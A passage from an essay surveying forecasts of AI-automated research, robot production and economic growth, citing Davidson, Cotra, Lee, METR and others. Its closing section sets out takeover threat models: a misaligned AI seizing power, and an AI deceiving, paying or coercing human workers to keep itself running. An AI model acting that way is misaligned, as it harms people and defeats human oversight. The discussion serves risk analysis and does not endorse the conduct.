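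Davidson also points out a trade-off between takeoff speed and timelines. If training AI that can do all cognitive work takes a given amount of computing power, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for such AI, because weaker systems do less to speed up its development. People would then have more years to prepare but see fewer signs that they needed to.

### What has changed since 2023

Davidson's model belongs to a tradition of forecasting AI from the computing power of the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AI with general human abilities for 2010 and later moved the date to 2040. A 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 2050. These forecasters had to assume how much AI would speed up its own development, because there was almost nothing to measure.

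METR investigated Anthropic using internal information and found that the company's AI improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI doing research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must have become. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If better methods alone made overall progress twice as fast, methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding new methods takes researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work sped up, researchers must have become four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times.

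Limited computing power for experiments therefore held back much of the gain, since a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work only doubled progress. But progress doubled while people still did part of the research, which is evidence that partial automation can raise growth rates considerably, at least in a field where most of the work happens on computers. This evidence comes from a single company, and METR's public report leaves out most of the findings its staff considered most informative.

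### Cotra's six milestones

Davidson's measure counts the tasks AI could do. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra instead proposes asking what would happen if the people, or the machines, disappeared. If every farmer stopped work today, ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle and output would fall by 100 percent. The same has always been true of every major industry. Cotra defines three points at which this changes.

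Machines reach adequacy in an industry when they can produce anything without people, however badly. They reach parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. They reach supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner only slows a computer down.

Cotra applies these tests to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the machines that make chips, power stations and everything else AI runs on. In April 2026 Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years, and the table shows approximate dates for that and the later steps.

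| Milestone | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By about 2028 | After AI has learned the physical skills and there are enough robots |
| Parity | About 2030 | As AI and robots spread further |
| Supremacy | About 2031 | Last of all |

The production milestones come later because they require mining, electrical engineering, chip-making and repairs. Cotra expects the AI that emerges from automated research to learn these skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, progress would mainly depend on making enough robots and putting AI to work in enough places.

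It may be hard to tell when AI becomes good enough to do AI research without people. In April, Cotra thought that AI agents left to do this research alone would get stuck within weeks, but wasn't certain. No company would test this by handing its research to AI that could barely do it. By November, Cotra's simplest extrapolation from METR's findings pointed to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Cotra's April dates for automating AI research now look too late.

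None of the milestones coincides exactly with very high growth. Parity in production is a better indicator of growth than adequacy, because reaching it means that machines contribute more than people to the output of the chain that builds them. But growth also depends on investment and construction.

### How soon machines could manage without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep multiplying if everyone died. Cotra considers this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

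Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their intelligence, which is improving fast. If so, better software could make use of bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal small injuries. Even an intelligent robot isn't worth buying if its elbow motor wears out after a week.

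Lee's scepticism comes from reporting on machines that seemed ready long before they became common. Six years before the debate, small delivery robots from Starship were carrying lunches around a university campus. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't widespread, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Self-driving cars could handle 99 percent of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

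Once someone has built a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion of them. Trends in robot production support that estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 30 times current output, implying that current output is about 17,000 a year. If output doubles every 10 to 16 months, as it has for established kinds of robots, and no humanoids wear out, there will be 100 million in about 10 to 15 years and a billion in 13 to 20.

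Very capable AI might shorten the time needed to scale up robot production by redesigning robots to avoid scarce parts or converting car factories to build robots. But new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Reaching 100 million robots within two years would require output to double about every seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with those construction times.

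Unwritten knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee imagines that all the employees of the world's chip factories vanish, leaving only the machines and textbooks. Restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting prevents a fault in a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, since chip-makers can't keep up with demand. AI that learns quickly could also rediscover it by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up chip production much, because chip-makers have probably automated most of the routine work already.

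Cotra also sees a way to reach self-sufficiency without humanoid robots. Superintelligent AI might direct people and laboratory equipment to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. The idea makes very short timelines harder to exclude, but nobody has shown that such machines could do the work of an industrial economy.

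Even if Lee is right about self-sufficiency, very high growth could come much earlier. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people carry parts, fix breakdowns and unload lorries, and expects firms to expand production this way. Under the formula for partial automation, if people still do 5 percent of today's work and σ is 0.3, output can rise 72-fold, as long as workers and capital adjust. A lasting need for people in mines and crawl spaces is therefore a strong argument against early self-sufficiency but a much weaker one against double-digit growth.

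### The gap between automated research and a robot economy

Forecasts for automating AI research have moved much closer than those for robots. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. All of the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029.

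METR's findings were the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4 percent. Extending recent trends in several ways gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They therefore think it quite possible that automated research and the ability to automate all white-collar work will arrive only months apart.

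A robot economy would still have to follow. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that AI that outperforms the best experts at every remote task could use human labour to build robots for itself, and might be able to make more of itself without people within a year or two. Starting from the AI Futures Project's most optimistic dates, that would be about 2030. If production of humanoid robots grows only as fast as that of established robots, there won't be 100 million humanoids until between 2037 and 2042.

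In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an interview with Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is in the same range. He sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent.

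Erdil expects a longer wait mainly because he doubts that a feedback loop in software alone would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. If the loop fades, progress depends on new chips, power stations and experience from real work, all of which take time to accumulate.

This fits Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 argument that explosive growth would come from huge investment in AI workers throughout the economy, and that regulation could delay it. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, which is still much less than repairing a chip factory would require.

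### What forecasters expect growth to be

Most forecasts of US growth remain far below double digits. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public.

| Forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Typical official and private long-run forecast | 1.7% |
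| Median in each of the five survey groups | 2.5% |
| Economists in the survey, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% |
| All experts in the survey, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% |
| Moll and Imas, next 10 to 15 years | 4 to 5% |
| Dario Amodei, on what AI could bring | 10 to 15% |

In the survey's rapid scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. Machines count as having an ability only if they are as cheap and reliable as people. Even in this scenario, the experts expect growth of only about 4 percent.

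Under the rule from Jones and Tonetti's model, 4 percent growth with σ at 0.3 requires machines to take over about 2.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, hardly faster than the past rate of about 2 percent. The experts seem to expect that firms and governments will take decades to use what AI can do, or that the last weak links will hold back most of the gains. They were asked to consider regulation, social norms and difficulties with integration. Robots in the scenario can also "assist" people rather than replace them everywhere, so a forecast of 4 percent does not assume an economy that machines can run alone.

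Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, not about how soon it will arrive. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups start from different beliefs and stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

Cotra tells 80,000 Hours that people who doubt AI will greatly accelerate growth start from the steady growth of the past 150 years. Those who expect an acceleration start from the last 10,000 years, during which growth rose from perhaps 0.1 percent a year to about 2 percent. The doubters have also seen many predictions of a revolution fail, while their opponents have seen critics name bottlenecks without showing that they would keep growth at 2 percent.

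Some disagreement comes from people using the same terms to mean different things. On a panel Cotra took part in, about seven of ten speakers expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything people can do, but eight of ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra questioned them about these answers, some said that AI with general human abilities more or less existed already.

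Recent developments have raised some forecasts, though not to double digits. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, estimated in September that current models and ways of using them could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, according to 赵's report on a discussion at Harvard, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026). He expects a delay because companies must first pay to reorganise their data and work. The labour economist Gad Levanon forecasts GDP growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031, barring a recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

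Spending on AI can raise GDP before AI does much work. EconoTimes cites an estimate that investment in AI contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the four quarters through September 2026. That could be the start of rapid automation or, equally, a construction boom that ends if investors lose confidence. Productivity outside the AI industry would better indicate which it was.

In the wager on 15 percent growth in US output per person by the end of 2033, Dwarkesh Patel sides with MacAskill and Robin Hanson with Moll, according to EconoTimes. The dispute is partly about timing, since Hanson took Moll's side even though he was an early source of the argument that fully automated manufacturing could bring very fast growth.

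The bet doesn't directly test whether very high growth needs full automation. By the same rule and with σ at 0.3, growth of 15 percent would require machines to take over about 10 percent of the remaining human tasks in a year. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15 percent without robots. If growth that fast does require a robot economy, MacAskill's side needs one by about the early 2030s to leave time for factories to expand. That is possible on Cotra's estimates and very unlikely on Lee's. If MacAskill's side lost, that would be evidence against fast timelines, but explosive growth could still follow in the 2040s.

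### Danger before growth

AI could do great harm without raising growth first. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous abilities. In the most extreme example, regulation keeps AI's economic effect close to zero until a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, suddenly takes power from people.

Breaking into computers, deceiving people and planning an attack are cognitive tasks, so AI could become very good at them while people still do physical work such as repairing the power grid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months. That is far too soon for a robot economy, and probably too soon for an unusual change in GDP.

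The counterargument is that AI has less power over people if it depends on them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AI running, and Lee agrees. These people work in mines, chip factories, power stations and telephone networks on several continents. If AI killed them, it would soon stop working. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for AI to drive humanity extinct deliberately. In Lee's scenario, machines need people for another fifty years, so this protection would last that long.

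But the protection is incomplete, because an AI that needs workers doesn't need them to consent, or even to know whom they work for. It could pay, deceive or threaten them. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers. To use their power, millions of workers would have to recognise the danger and act together.

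AI's dependence on people also wouldn't stop people from using AI to attack each other, and it wouldn't stop an AI that misjudged what it needed or didn't care whether it survived. It is a good argument against a disaster in which AI calmly decides to replace everyone, but a weak one against these others.

How much protection remains depends on how many people AI needs. Ten million workers spread around the world would be hard to control, but Cotra points out that a few hundred or a few thousand could be coerced, or might help willingly. If the last few tasks held back output, the number of people needed could fall a long way while growth still looked ordinary. If very high growth requires full automation, AI may no longer need anyone by the time that growth shows up in GDP. Cotra wants researchers to map the work behind AI production and track how many people it still takes.
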